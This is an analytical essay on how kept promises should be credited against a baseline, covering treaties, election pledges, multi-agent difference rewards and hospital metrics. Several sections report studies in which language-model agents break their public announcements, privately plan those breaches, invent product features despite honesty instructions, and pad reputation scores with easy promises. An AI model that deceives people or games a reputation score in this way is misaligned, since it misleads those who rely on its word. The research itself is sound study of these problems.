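# Crediting kept promises by what they add, and how promisers can manipulate the baseline

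## Kept promises and the question of what would have happened anyway

People use promises to judge what to expect from one another, and records of kept promises to decide whom to trust. Lenders look at past repayments, voters at past pledges, and governments at how other governments have treated past treaties. Software agents that buy and sell have recently begun to choose trading partners in much the same way. In each case, someone has to decide how much credit a kept promise deserves. The simplest rule gives every kept promise one point, but this lets an agent collect points by promising to do what it was going to do anyway.

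One fix is to credit a promise only for what it added. This means comparing what happened with the baseline, which is what would have happened without the promise. The baseline is the difficult part because nobody observes it, the promiser often knows more about it than anyone else, and a promiser who earns credit for beating it would like it to be low.

*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) defines a promise, for machines as well as people, as an announcement of fact or behaviour by a promiser to a promisee, in front of some set of witnesses, whose outcome nobody has yet assessed. An observer counts the promise as kept if, in that observer's judgement, what happened complies with what the promiser announced. Bergstra and Burgess remark that their definition does not strictly need a causal link between the promiser's behaviour and the outcome, though one would expect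 some link. A promise can therefore be kept even if the promiser made no difference to the outcome. If a shop promises that a customer will have milk by Friday and then forgets, the promise can still count as kept if a neighbour happens to bring some round.

### The promise game

In a hypothetical large group, agents meet repeatedly in pairs, mostly as strangers. In each round, one agent announces what it will do for the other, who checks the announcer's record and either accepts or declines. If the other accepts, the promiser acts, and onlookers record whether the act matched the announcement. Agents use these records to choose partners in later rounds, so keeping a promise may require a sacrifice now but brings benefits later.

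Models often break their promises when there are no later rounds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six single-round games. Each model made a public announcement, which the researchers had assigned, and then privately chose an action. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In the games with only two options, they departed more than 70% of the time when doing so would benefit them individually. This suggests that they had little reason to break many of the announcements they honoured.

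A reputation for keeping promises can support cooperation when commitments are public. In the simulations in *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023), 100 players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Before they play, each may offer to commit to cooperation, and if both offer, the commitment becomes public. Everyone then judges cooperation under a commitment as good and defection under a commitment as bad, while whatever players do without one leaves their reputation unchanged. Under these rules, players who commit only with partners they trust, and cooperate only when committed, become very common, and cooperation reaches high levels.

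But in this model, Krellner and Han predict the same reputation for players who cooperate only when they have committed and players who cooperate no matter what. That reputation is 1 − ε, where ε is the chance that an observer mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. The player who cooperates only when committed would have defected without the promise, so its partner owes the whole benefit to the commitment. The unconditional cooperator would have provided the same benefit without a promise. A promiser's *default* is what it would have done had it promised nothing. These two players have different defaults but identical records. This does little harm in a game with only one thing to promise, but it matters more once promisers can choose what to promise.

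### Why easy promises score well

An agent's *kept-promise score* is the share of its promises that it has kept, regardless of what they were worth. Credit histories are close to such a score. As Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) point out in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, "Repaying a loan counts the same whether the terms were easy or harsh." They also note that a student who must hold a minimum grade average to keep a scholarship can meet it with easy courses or hard ones, and that eBay's summary score at the time gave the number of negative ratings but not the prices of the items involved.

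In their model, one player decides whether to trust another, the "temptee". If she honours the trust, both get 1. If she betrays it, the first player gets −1 and she gets 1 + *x*, where *x* is the strength of her temptation, drawn afresh every round. Only she learns *x*, and it never enters her record. At equilibrium she betrays whenever *x* exceeds a threshold that depends on how many betrayals are already on her record. So she honours trust only when the temptation happens to be weak enough. A round with *x* at zero, where she had nothing to gain from betrayal, looks the same on her record as a round with *x* just under the threshold.

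In that model, temptations come by chance, but an agent that picks its own promises can raise its score by choosing easy ones. Suppose it has kept 6 out of 10 hard promises, for a score of 60%. It then makes 30 more promises to do things it could hardly fail to do, and keeps them all. Its score rises to 36 out of 40, or 90%, though its conduct has not changed.

The incentive to make easy promises is probably stronger where customers consider the length of a record as well as its quality. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) assume that demand for an AI agent rises with both its reputation level and the amount of evidence behind it. Their main application is blockchain markets, where ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum network in August 2025, provides public registries of agents' identities and reputations. They are concerned with agents that exploit a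 good reputation and then return under a new name. But if their assumption about demand is right, keeping easy promises also increases demand in two ways, by raising an agent's score and by lengthening its record.

Rating rules can have this weakness without anyone intending it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models play both buyers and sellers. A purchase earns a thumbs-up if the product meets or exceeds its advertised quality, so a seller who advertises and ships low quality gets the same thumbs-up as one who advertises and ships high quality. The public counts do not separate the two, so a seller could in principle build its reputation on cheap goods and then use it to lie about an expensive product. Aperjis and colleagues had the same worry about eBay.

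The best-known argument that this happens outside models concerns treaties. By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with their international agreements, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has missed that an orchestra with less rehearsal time can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

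Downs and colleagues argue that compliance is high largely because most treaties that states sign ask for only modest departures from what they would have done without a treaty, so they have little to gain from breaking them. They illustrate this with a model of two countries whose tariffs would each be 100% without an agreement. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to make them comply. The largest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37%, and that requires the threat of permanent retaliation. Perfect compliance with the 5% treaty would therefore not show how the same two countries would behave under a demanding one.

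Election pledges offer a more direct count. In *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) found that governing parties in 12 countries at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of the 8,547 pledges they had made, or 59%. They fulfilled 671 of the 755 pledges to leave something as it was, or 89%. Without these, the rate for promises of change is 56%. A party could therefore raise its score by making more promises to keep the status quo.

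An easy promise can still have value, though. A pledge to leave pensions alone may matter a great deal to pensioners, particularly if a rival party means to cut them, and Thomson and colleagues make the same point about status quo pledges in general. They also doubt that experienced parties limit their promises to what they can deliver. US Republican Party platforms, for example, regularly promised a constitutional amendment against abortion that had almost no chance of passing. Parties want to please supporters and to have something to bargain with, and nobody elects them on their kept-promise score alone. The incentive to make easy promises should be strongest where success depends almost entirely on the score, as it might in a market of anonymous agents.

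### Three baselines

Discounting easy promises requires a baseline, which is the value that would have resulted without the thing being credited. *Counterfactual credit* is the value that resulted when the promiser kept the promise, minus this baseline. Value that would not have come about anyway is *additional*. The hard part is deciding what to remove when setting the baseline, because there are at least three candidates.

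The *no-act baseline* is the value if the promiser does not do what it promised and everyone else carries on. Comparing against this baseline shows how much the act mattered. Shi and colleagues use a version of it to sort broken promises into harmful and harmless ones. They compute the group's welfare with the announced action and with the action the model took instead, assuming in both cases that the other players do what they announced.

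The *no-promise baseline* is what the same promiser would have done by default if it had not made the promise, which may well be the same thing it promised to do. Comparing what the promiser did with this baseline shows how much the promise mattered. Downs and colleagues have this baseline in mind when they measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far the treaty moves states from the course they would have taken without it. Because they lack a trustworthy theoretical estimate of that course, they suggest using the state of affairs at signing or a projection of the trend up to then. They concede that either is quite crude.

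Another option is the *no-promiser baseline*, the value there would have been if the promiser had never been around. It helps show whether the promiser was needed at all, which matters when deciding whether to admit it to a group or pay it to stay. Elections again show that a promiser may not have been needed. In Germany, Thomson and colleagues found, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition came true at least in part. Sometimes a governing party had made a similar promise, sometimes any government would have enacted the policy, and sometimes the government took over a popular idea and the credit for it. A *substitute* is an agent that would have supplied some of the value if the promiser had not.

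### A delivery worth 10

Later sections return to the following simple example. A supplier promises a delivery worth 10 to the promisee, and it delivers. If it had promised nothing, it would still have delivered with probability 0.7. If it does not deliver, a substitute provides something worth 4.

Under the no-act baseline, the supplier's credit would be 10 if there were no substitute, because the promisee would get 0 without the delivery. With the substitute, the promisee would still get 4, so the credit is 6.

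Now the no-promise baseline. Without the promise, the promisee gets 10 with probability 0.7 and the substitute's 4 with probability 0.3:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

The credit is 10 − 8.2 = 1.8, less than a third of the 6 that the same delivery received before.

Suppose the substitute does the same thing whether the supplier fails to deliver or never existed. Then the no-promiser baseline is 4 and the credit is 6, the same as with the no-act baseline. But the two baselines can differ. A substitute who knows there is no supplier might prepare properly and bring something worth more than 4, while one who expects the supplier to deliver might keep nothing in stock.

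| Taken away | Baseline without a substitute | Credit | Baseline with the substitute | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The promise | 7 | 3 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| The promiser | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

There is a tidy relation between the 6 and the 1.8. Write *v* for the value of the delivery, *s* for what the substitute brings and *p* for the probability of delivery by default. The no-act credit is *v* − *s*. The no-promise credit is

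*v* − [*pv* + (1 − *p*)*s*] = (1 − *p*)(*v* − *s*),

which is the no-act credit multiplied by the chance that the supplier would not have delivered anyway: 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. A promise to do something certain (*p* = 1) earns nothing by this measure, however valuable the act. A promise to do something that the promiser would never otherwise have done (*p* = 0) earns the full no-act credit.

The 1.8 is an average. The promise changed nothing in seven cases out of ten and added 6 in the other three, and an observer who sees the delivery arrive cannot tell which kind of case it was. The calculation also assumes that the promise affects only the odds of delivery. If the promisee slept or planned better because of it, that gain should be added. And if the promisee relied on the promise and sent the substitute away, a failure to deliver now loses them the full 10, so making a promise can itself shift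 the no-act baseline.

A supplier that ignores its promises and does what it would have done anyway has a kept-promise score of 70%. Two other suppliers each make ten promises of the same delivery, with the same substitute available. One would have made all ten deliveries anyway and does so, which gives it a score of 100% even though its promises added nothing. The other would have made none but makes eight, so it scores 80% and its promises added 8 × 6 = 48. Anyone who chooses partners by score will take the supplier whose promises added nothing, which may or may not be a mistake, depending on what they wanted to know.

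### Three positions on credit

One position is that keeping a promise should itself earn the credit, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. On this view, people want reputations so they can predict what an agent will do. Bergstra and Burgess's *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2006) defines trust as an agent's expectation that another will keep a promise. A reputation is a valuation of an agent's behaviour that others pass along. A second position credits a promiser only with the difference from what would have happened otherwise, so the delivery earns 1.8, or 6 if the act is what counts. A third divides the credit between the promiser and the others who could have supplied the value, using the Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the agents could have joined.

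Whichever of these positions one takes, the promiser has an advantage over the people who give the credit. The 0.7 is a fact about the supplier's own plans. The supplier may also know better than the promisee whether a substitute is available, and may be able to influence whether there is one. If keeping a promise earns the credit, a supplier can promise only what it was going to do anyway. If the credit depends on a baseline, the supplier has a reason to make the 0.7 or the 4 look smaller than it is, or to actually reduce it, and the promisee sees only that the delivery came.

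## The case for crediting the keeping itself

People usually look up a promiser's record to decide whether to accept a promise. They know from the promise what they are being offered, but not whether they will get it. If the purpose of a reputation is to help them predict this, the record should count how often the promiser has kept its word. How much its earlier promises added for other people may not help with that prediction.

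Bergstra and Burgess treat trust as an expectation of this kind and estimate it separately for each type of promise, so an agent might trust a colleague to finish the work but not to turn up on time. They also think there is rarely enough evidence to estimate reliability properly, so any figure is partly a matter of policy. A figure based on hearsay is even less certain. Suppose one agent reports a supplier's reliability as 0.9, and a second agent trusts such reports at 0.8. The second agent could multiply the two and trust the supplier at 0.72, but Bergstra and Burgess stress that it doesn't have to.

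A promised delivery worth 10 to a promisee with no substitute has an expected value of 9.5 if the supplier keeps its word 95% of the time, and 7 if it does so 70% of the time. The promisee learns the value of the delivery from the promise and estimates the chance of receiving it from the supplier's record. This partly answers the worry about easy promises, since a supplier with a perfect record of trivial promises must still offer something valuable before anyone gains much by accepting. But a supplier that keeps trivial promises may not keep valuable ones.

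### A reputation for honesty

Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, work out when a reputation of this kind benefits the firm that has it. In their model, a firm deals with a long series of customers, each of whom comes only once. In each round the firm privately learns its costs and, perhaps imperfectly, which actions it will be able to take. It then announces what it intends to do. The customer sees this announcement and a record of whether the firm did what it announced in each earlier round, but not the earlier announcements themselves. The customer then decides whether to buy, while the firm decides what to supply.

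Customers do not know whether a firm is honest or opportunistic. An honest firm chooses its announcements to suit itself, but then does what it announced whenever it can. It may announce shoddy goods, as long as it supplies them. An opportunistic firm also chooses its announcements to suit itself, but does not hold itself to them.

In their main example, a customer who buys gains 2 from high quality and loses 3 from low quality. The firm earns 2 by selling low quality. It earns 1 by selling high quality when its costs are low, which happens half the time, and loses 1 by doing so when they are high. If customers believe its announcements, the firm does best to announce high quality when costs are low and low quality when they are high. Customers then buy only when costs are low, so the firm earns 0.5 per round on average. A firm that customers trust to supply high quality every time would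 average zero, because its losses in high-cost rounds would cancel its gains in the others. So a reputation for honesty is worth more to this firm than a reputation for quality, because it lets the firm adapt to its costs without misleading anyone.

Half the kept promises on this firm's record come from rounds in which it announced low quality and nobody bought. These promises were easy to keep and added nothing, but counting them does no harm here, because the next customer can read the new announcement and only wants to know whether to believe it.

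A customer should buy after an announcement of high quality if the chance that it is true exceeds 0.6, since 2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4. To see how a record gets a firm over that line, suppose customers start with a 10% belief that the firm is honest, and think an opportunist would keep its word 30% of the time. They then expect the announcement to hold with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and stay away. If the firm produces high quality anyway, at a loss, the chance that it is honest rises to 0.1/0.37, or 27%. After a second kept promise it rises to 55%. The next announcement is then credible with probability 0.69, and customers buy. (This holds the opportunist's behaviour fixed and ignores anything customers might infer from the choice of announcement. The full model does neither.)

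The general argument is similar. Customers who refuse to act on an announcement must think there is a good chance that the firm will break its word. If the firm keeps its word in such a round, they must then think it more likely to be honest. If the firm always knows what it can do and keeps its word, customers can disbelieve it only a limited number of times. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient firm of either type then earns close to the most it could get by binding itself in advance. The result also holds if the firm is occasionally mistaken about what it can do, and if customers see the record with some errors.

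A less intuitive condition is that each action must sometimes be the only one open to the firm, for example because a worker is ill or an inspector is on the premises. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that without this condition, both types of firm can end up announcing and supplying low quality in every round, with customers never buying. Customers would take a firm that announced high quality for an opportunist, so the honest firm has no reason to try and earns nothing despite its perfect record.

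If inspections sometimes force the firm to supply high quality, however, an honest firm will sometimes have to announce high quality, so customers can no longer treat that announcement as proof of dishonesty. Suppose high quality is the only option in 1% of rounds and low quality is the only option in another 1%. The formula in the 2020 version then guarantees a patient firm at least 0.46 per round, out of a possible total of about 0.5.

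When it makes the announcement, the firm must also nearly always know what it will be able to do. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised to share its domestic profits with its workers, and then unexpected losses at its foreign operations wiped out the surplus. A bare record would show a broken promise whether or not the company had meant to pay. Where such surprises are common, even a firm that keeps its word whenever it can may lose its reputation.

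Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which a firm can do worse when customers see all its past announcements and actions, rather than only whether it kept its promises. With the fuller record, an opportunistic firm cannot build a reputation just by keeping its word. It must also announce the kinds of things an honest firm would announce, and these may not be profitable for it. In the example there is an equilibrium in which the firm's payoff is 1.75, when it could have had nearly 2. This lends some support to a bare record of kept and broken promises, but I don't think it is much of a reason to prefer one in practice.

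The example concerns the promiser's payoff in one equilibrium, not the customers' payoff. The main result also holds, under slightly stronger assumptions, if each customer can look up a limited number of past announcements.

A more important limitation is that the model's honest firm keeps every promise, large or small, so any kept promise is evidence that it will keep the next one. If real promisers keep small promises and break large ones, a record of kept small promises may mislead customers. The theorem also doesn't cover how customers fare against an opportunist that builds up a good record and then exploits it.

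### What a promise adds to a likely delivery

A promise can be useful even when the promiser would have acted anyway, because the promisee can plan around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) traces versions of this idea through several philosophers. Thomas Hobbes held that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow if no power can enforce the agreement. Joseph Raz argued that promises are valuable partly because they make it easier for people to cooperate and depend on one another.

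In the delivery example so far, the promisee has received the substitute, worth 4, at no cost whenever the supplier failed. Suppose instead that the promisee must arrange for the substitute in advance, at a cost of 1, and gets nothing if the delivery fails and they have not prepared. If the chance of delivery is *q*, the promisee expects 10*q* without preparing and 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) − 1 with preparation. Preparing is worthwhile if 4(1 − *q*) is more than 1, that is, if *q* is below 0.75.

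| Chance of delivery | Expected value without preparing | Expected value with preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Now suppose a supplier is certain to deliver whether or not it promises, but the promisee puts the chance at only 0.7. Without a promise, the promisee prepares, the delivery arrives, and the promisee ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. If the supplier promises and the promisee believes it, the promisee skips the preparation and gets 10. The promise was worth 1, even though it did not affect the delivery.

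If the supplier's default really is to deliver with probability 0.7, the promisee expects 7.2 without the promise and gets 10 when the supplier makes and keeps it. Of the 2.8 difference, 1.8 comes from the greater chance of delivery and 1 is saved on preparation.

The promisee saves that 1 only if they believe the promise, which depends on the supplier's record. They would keep preparing if the supplier had a kept-promise score of 70%, but would stop if the score were 95%. The score also helps them choose between the supplier that would have made all its deliveries anyway, which scores 100%, and the one that would have made none without promising but keeps 80% of its promises. The promisee can expect 10 from the first and 8 from the second, so they should choose the first, at least if they can deal with only one supplier and get nothing from the one they turn down.

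One could reply that the 1 is itself a difference made by the promise, so someone who wants to credit only differences can include it. That seems right, so the assurance argument does not refute the use of baselines. But it does show that a baseline that considers only the promised act leaves something out, and why keeping an unnecessary promise can matter to people other than the promisee. If the supplier broke its word because the promise had added nothing, later promisees would have less reason to rely on its promises and would go back to paying for preparation.

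Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, is less sympathetic to promisees who rely on a promise. Under his Downstream Principle, the receiving agent has the final say over the outcome. If a provider lets it down, it has only its own policy to blame, because it could have planned for failure and found more than one provider. In the delivery example, planning for failure is worthwhile when the chance of delivery is below 0.75. When the chance is 0.95, preparing costs 1 and saves only 0.2 on average, so a promisee who always prepared would lose much of the benefit of dealing with reliable suppliers.

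Some philosophers think promisees want more than a good forecast. David Owens, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a promised lift home. The promise gives the passenger the right to require the driver to make the trip, and Owens thinks people often want this kind of authority for its own sake. If he is right, a driver who was already going that way still gives the passenger something by promising, because the driver is no longer free to change plans. The value of that authority is hard to estimate in the delivery example, but a score based only on added deliveries would leave it out.

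### Promising the obvious

Assurance is worth nothing to a promisee who is already sure the act will be done. In *What is a Speech Act?* (1965), the philosopher John Searle lists conditions for a promise to be free of defects. Two of them are that the promisee would prefer the act to be done, and that it is not obvious to both sides that the promiser will do it in the normal course of events. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, lists the second condition among those in Searle's 1969 book.

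Searle's reason is that a speech act needs a point. If a lecturer tells Smith to pay attention, the audience will assume that Smith's attention was in doubt. Likewise, a happily married man who promises not to leave his wife in the next week will probably worry her. A promise could also make a promisee who had taken the delivery for granted wonder why the supplier felt the need to give it. If their confidence then drops below 0.75, they will spend 1 on preparations they would not otherwise have made.

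Searle's condition builds a kind of baseline into promising, because it compares the promised act with what would normally happen, but this baseline is one of shared expectations. The supplier that was secretly certain to deliver satisfies the condition because the promisee did not know. The same promise earns no credit if it is measured only by its effect on the delivery. The condition is also a threshold, because Searle does not ask how uncertain an act was once it is uncertain enough for a promise to have a point.

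A defender of plain keeping could therefore accept the condition and leave obvious promises out of the score. The agent described earlier raised its score from 60% to 90% by adding 30 promises it could hardly fail to keep. If everyone could see how easy those promises were, they would not count and the score would return to 60%, but they would still count if only the agent knew. So the condition removes the crudest padding, but not padding that relies on the promiser knowing more than the promisee.

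Searle's condition is also a looser test than the assurance argument implies. A promisee who already puts the chance of delivery at 0.8 was not going to prepare for failure anyway, so a promise that leaves the odds of delivery unchanged saves them nothing. The condition still allows that promise, because delivery is not obvious.

Anyone who counts kept promises also has to decide which statements are promises. Ogleznev discusses research by the linguist Inge Egner on "polite" promises in some West African cultures, including the Koma of rural Ghana. A guest may say he will come to a ceremony when both he and the host know he will not. He says it to show that he cares about the relationship, and neither treats it as binding. A scorer unaware of this would record a broken promise where neither party saw one.

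### Whether AI agents keep their word

A record of kept promises is most useful when agents differ in how reliable they are. If every agent always kept its word, we would learn nothing from the record. Recent tests suggest that language models are far from always keeping theirs.

Individual models ranged from 29.4% (Qwen3-30B) to 68.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) around the 56.6% average that Shi and colleagues found in single-round games. The researchers assigned each model an action, and the prompt told the model that it had publicly announced that action and should maximise its own payout. They tested every distinct combination of announcements, including some that a sensible agent would be unlikely to make. The average is therefore not an estimate of how often models break promises they chose to make. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break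 its own too, but this experiment could not test that.

They also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the models, the reasoning in a majority of cases showed little or no awareness of going back on anything. Perhaps these models simply chose the action with the highest payoff and gave little attention to what they had supposedly said. If so, they resemble the supplier that ignores its promises and keeps 70% of them by coincidence.

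In *When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models make their own announcements. They put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five to play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and it could see these ratings when planning the next round.

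The same model's reliability varied widely between games. In groups made up of a single model, Claude never broke its word in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, but broke it 61.9% of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in the effort game and 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Llama's rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already privately planned more than 90% of the breaches.

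These figures support keeping a record, but they are evidence against using a single overall score. A partner who knew only that GPT-5.2 kept 84.7% of its announcements in the effort game would badly misjudge its behavior in the Diner's Dilemma, where it kept 3.3%. Bergstra and Burgess's definition of trust implies separate scores for separate kinds of promise, which would have avoided this mistake. The figures also suggest that these models are not much like the theory's honest firm, which keeps its word whatever the promise is about.

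Repeating the game sometimes led agents to keep their word more often. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in every round, and in the volunteering game it became less reliable over time. This is a limited test of reputation because the groups were fixed. The other agents might stop trusting one that broke its word, but they could not leave and deal with someone else.

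When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4, but their payoffs stayed at 2 each, below the 3 that everyone would have earned by ordering the cheap dish. They had become truthful, which helps anyone who wants to predict what they will do, but no more cooperative.

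An agent could lose out by taking others at their word. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think this happened because Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, so seeing the others break their word did not protect the Llama agent.

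A record may do little to change an agent's conduct unless the agent connects the record with its own actions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) simulated a market of 30 merchants run by language models. Under competitive pressure, the four models tested invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite an instruction to be honest. These were false claims about existing products rather than broken promises, but buyers rely on both in much the same way.

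The simulated platform could not check the claims, so it lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced their sales, when complaints rose above the level that honest sellers receive by mistake. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, but only 91% under a strong flat penalty that made no allowance for mistaken complaints.

The rating penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues then added a short note telling the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them. The note didn't mention honesty. It appeared once a merchant's rating had fallen and stayed for the rest of the run. With the penalty and the note together, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. If promises work the same way, publishing a kept-promise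 score might do little by itself to make such agents more reliable, though it would still help others avoid the unreliable ones.

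## The case for crediting only the difference a promise makes

A promisee deciding whether to rely on a supplier mainly needs to know if the delivery will arrive, but someone deciding which promises to ask for or pay for needs to know how much better things will be if the supplier makes the promise and keeps it. For that purpose, a supplier that was going to deliver anyway is a poor choice, however good its record. This is the main reason to use counterfactual credit, which credits a kept promise only for the difference it made.

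Suppose a supplier has time to make one more promise. It could promise a delivery worth 10 that it will make in any case, or a repair worth 5 that it would otherwise skip. Either promise, if kept, would add the same amount to a score that counts kept promises, and the delivery would add more to a score that counts the value of the promised act. Counterfactual credit is 0 for the delivery and 5 for the repair. Promisees end up with 10 if the supplier promises the delivery and 15 if it promises the repair, so here counterfactual credit gives the supplier the right incentive.

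The Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes a similar argument about charities. If Pepsi wins customers from a rival, its shareholders gain even if nobody drinks more cola. But a charity that wins funding from an equally capable charity adds almost no social good, so growth is a poor measure of its success.

### Why the incentive works

Researchers who train teams of software agents have a formal version of this argument. They want the team as a whole to do well, but each agent learns from its own reward, so they need rewards that lead the agents to help the team. Write G(*a*) for the total value when the agents take the actions *a*. The *difference reward* of agent *i* is

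D(*a*) = G(*a*) − G(*a* without *i*'s action).

The second term is the total value if everyone else acts as before and agent *i* does nothing, or takes some fixed default action. This makes the difference reward a form of counterfactual credit with a no-act baseline.

Now suppose agent *i* changes its action, so that *a* becomes *a*′, while the others carry on as they were. Call the second term B. It is the same before and after, so it cancels:

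D(*a*′) − D(*a*) = [G(*a*′) − B] − [G(*a*) − B] = G(*a*′) − G(*a*).

Whatever the change adds for the agent, it also adds to the total, so the action that maximises D also maximises G, given what the others are doing.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a version of this proof and a traffic example that shows why it is useful. Six drivers travel between two towns, three on each of two routes, and each trip has a cost of 83. A new road then links the two routes and creates a third path. If all the drivers choose the lowest-cost path for themselves, they settle at two on each path, and the cost of every trip rises to 92.

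One of the two drivers on the new road could return to an old route, but she stays because her own cost would rise from 92 to 93, even though the total cost for all six drivers would fall from 552 to 524. Under a difference reward, she would bear the whole cost that her trip adds, which is 153 on the new road and 125 on the old route, so she would switch. The other driver on the new road would then also have a reason to leave it, which would bring everyone's cost back to 83.

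The drivers' individual costs add up to the total cost, yet the drivers still do harm when each minimises their own. Wolpert and Tumer conclude that individual rewards can sum to the total reward without giving anyone an incentive to increase that total.

The proof requires that the second term not depend on anything the agent does, and this condition matters a great deal for promises. In the example of the delivery worth 10, with a substitute worth 4, the supplier's no-act credit is 6. If the supplier persuades the substitute to leave town and then delivers, its credit D rises to 10, but the promisee still gets 10, so G is unchanged.

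Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by setting everything the agent affects, including its action, to a fixed value such as zero, so the second term cannot respond to the agent. They call the result the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it is loosely the difference between the world as it is and a world in which the agent never existed. But they acknowledge that this second world may never have been possible. To work out what would really have happened without a promise, we have to consider how other people would have reacted, and the promiser may be able to influence that.

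The incentive in the proof does not require an accurate baseline. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states more generally that one can subtract any quantity that is independent of the agent. One could even subtract nothing and give every agent the full total, but according to Wolpert and Tumer, an agent in a large group can then hardly detect its own effect among everyone else's.

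Accurate baselines become important when agents can choose what to promise, because a promiser can then look for promises where the scorer subtracts too low a baseline.

Later researchers have mostly looked for easier ways to calculate the second term. Because the default action is often hard to choose, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) avoided using one in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Their method, COMA, tested on battles in the video game StarCraft, compares the result of an agent's action with the average result of the actions it might have taken in that situation, weighted by how likely it was to take each. This baseline depends on the agent's habits, but Foerster and colleagues show that on average it does not change the direction in which the agent learns. That result applies to a training procedure, and it would offer little reassurance about a promiser that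 knew its habits set its baseline and could plan its behavior with that in mind.

Language-model researchers also use this idea. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training such models, lists two methods that compare a team's result with and without one agent's turn. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. They trained pairs of models on mathematics problems, with a "Thinker" writing out some reasoning and a "Solver" using it to produce an answer. The Thinker's credit is the score of that answer minus the score of the Solver working alone, so the Thinker gets no credit when the Solver would have been right anyway.

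In the main experiment, Li and colleagues compared difference credit with giving both models the same reward. On the test most like the training problems, difference credit raised accuracy for all four base models, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. The method also needed extra computation, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence that difference credit works better in practice, at least for this kind of team.

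### Choosing the easy cases

Scoring hospitals without a baseline can harm patients. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts from a 2003 finding by Dranove and colleagues that severely ill patients fared much worse after New York's health department published surgical death rates. Hospitals improved their figures by operating on healthier patients.

In the model that Wang and colleagues use, a regulator chooses a formula for rewarding a hospital, and the hospital then chooses whom to treat. Here is a small example with three patients:

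| Patient | Survival without surgery | Survival with surgery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 98% | 97% | −1 point |
| Moderately ill | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Severely ill | 30% | 60% | +30 points |

A hospital that wants the highest average survival among its surgical patients will operate only on the mildly ill patient, who would have been slightly better off without surgery. If the regulator rewards the average difference surgery makes to patients' chances of survival, the hospital will operate only on the severely ill patient, because adding the moderately ill one would reduce its average from 30 to 20. If the regulator rewards the total difference, the hospital will operate on both the severely and moderately ill patients, for a total of 40.

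Wang and colleagues prove the same thing in general. When the formula leaves out what would have happened without treatment, the loss to patients can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting that baseline ensures that the hospital does at least as well as it would by treating nobody. Rewarding the total instead of the average then removes the remaining loss. These results assume that the regulator can estimate untreated outcomes without bias and knows everything about the patients that the hospital knows.

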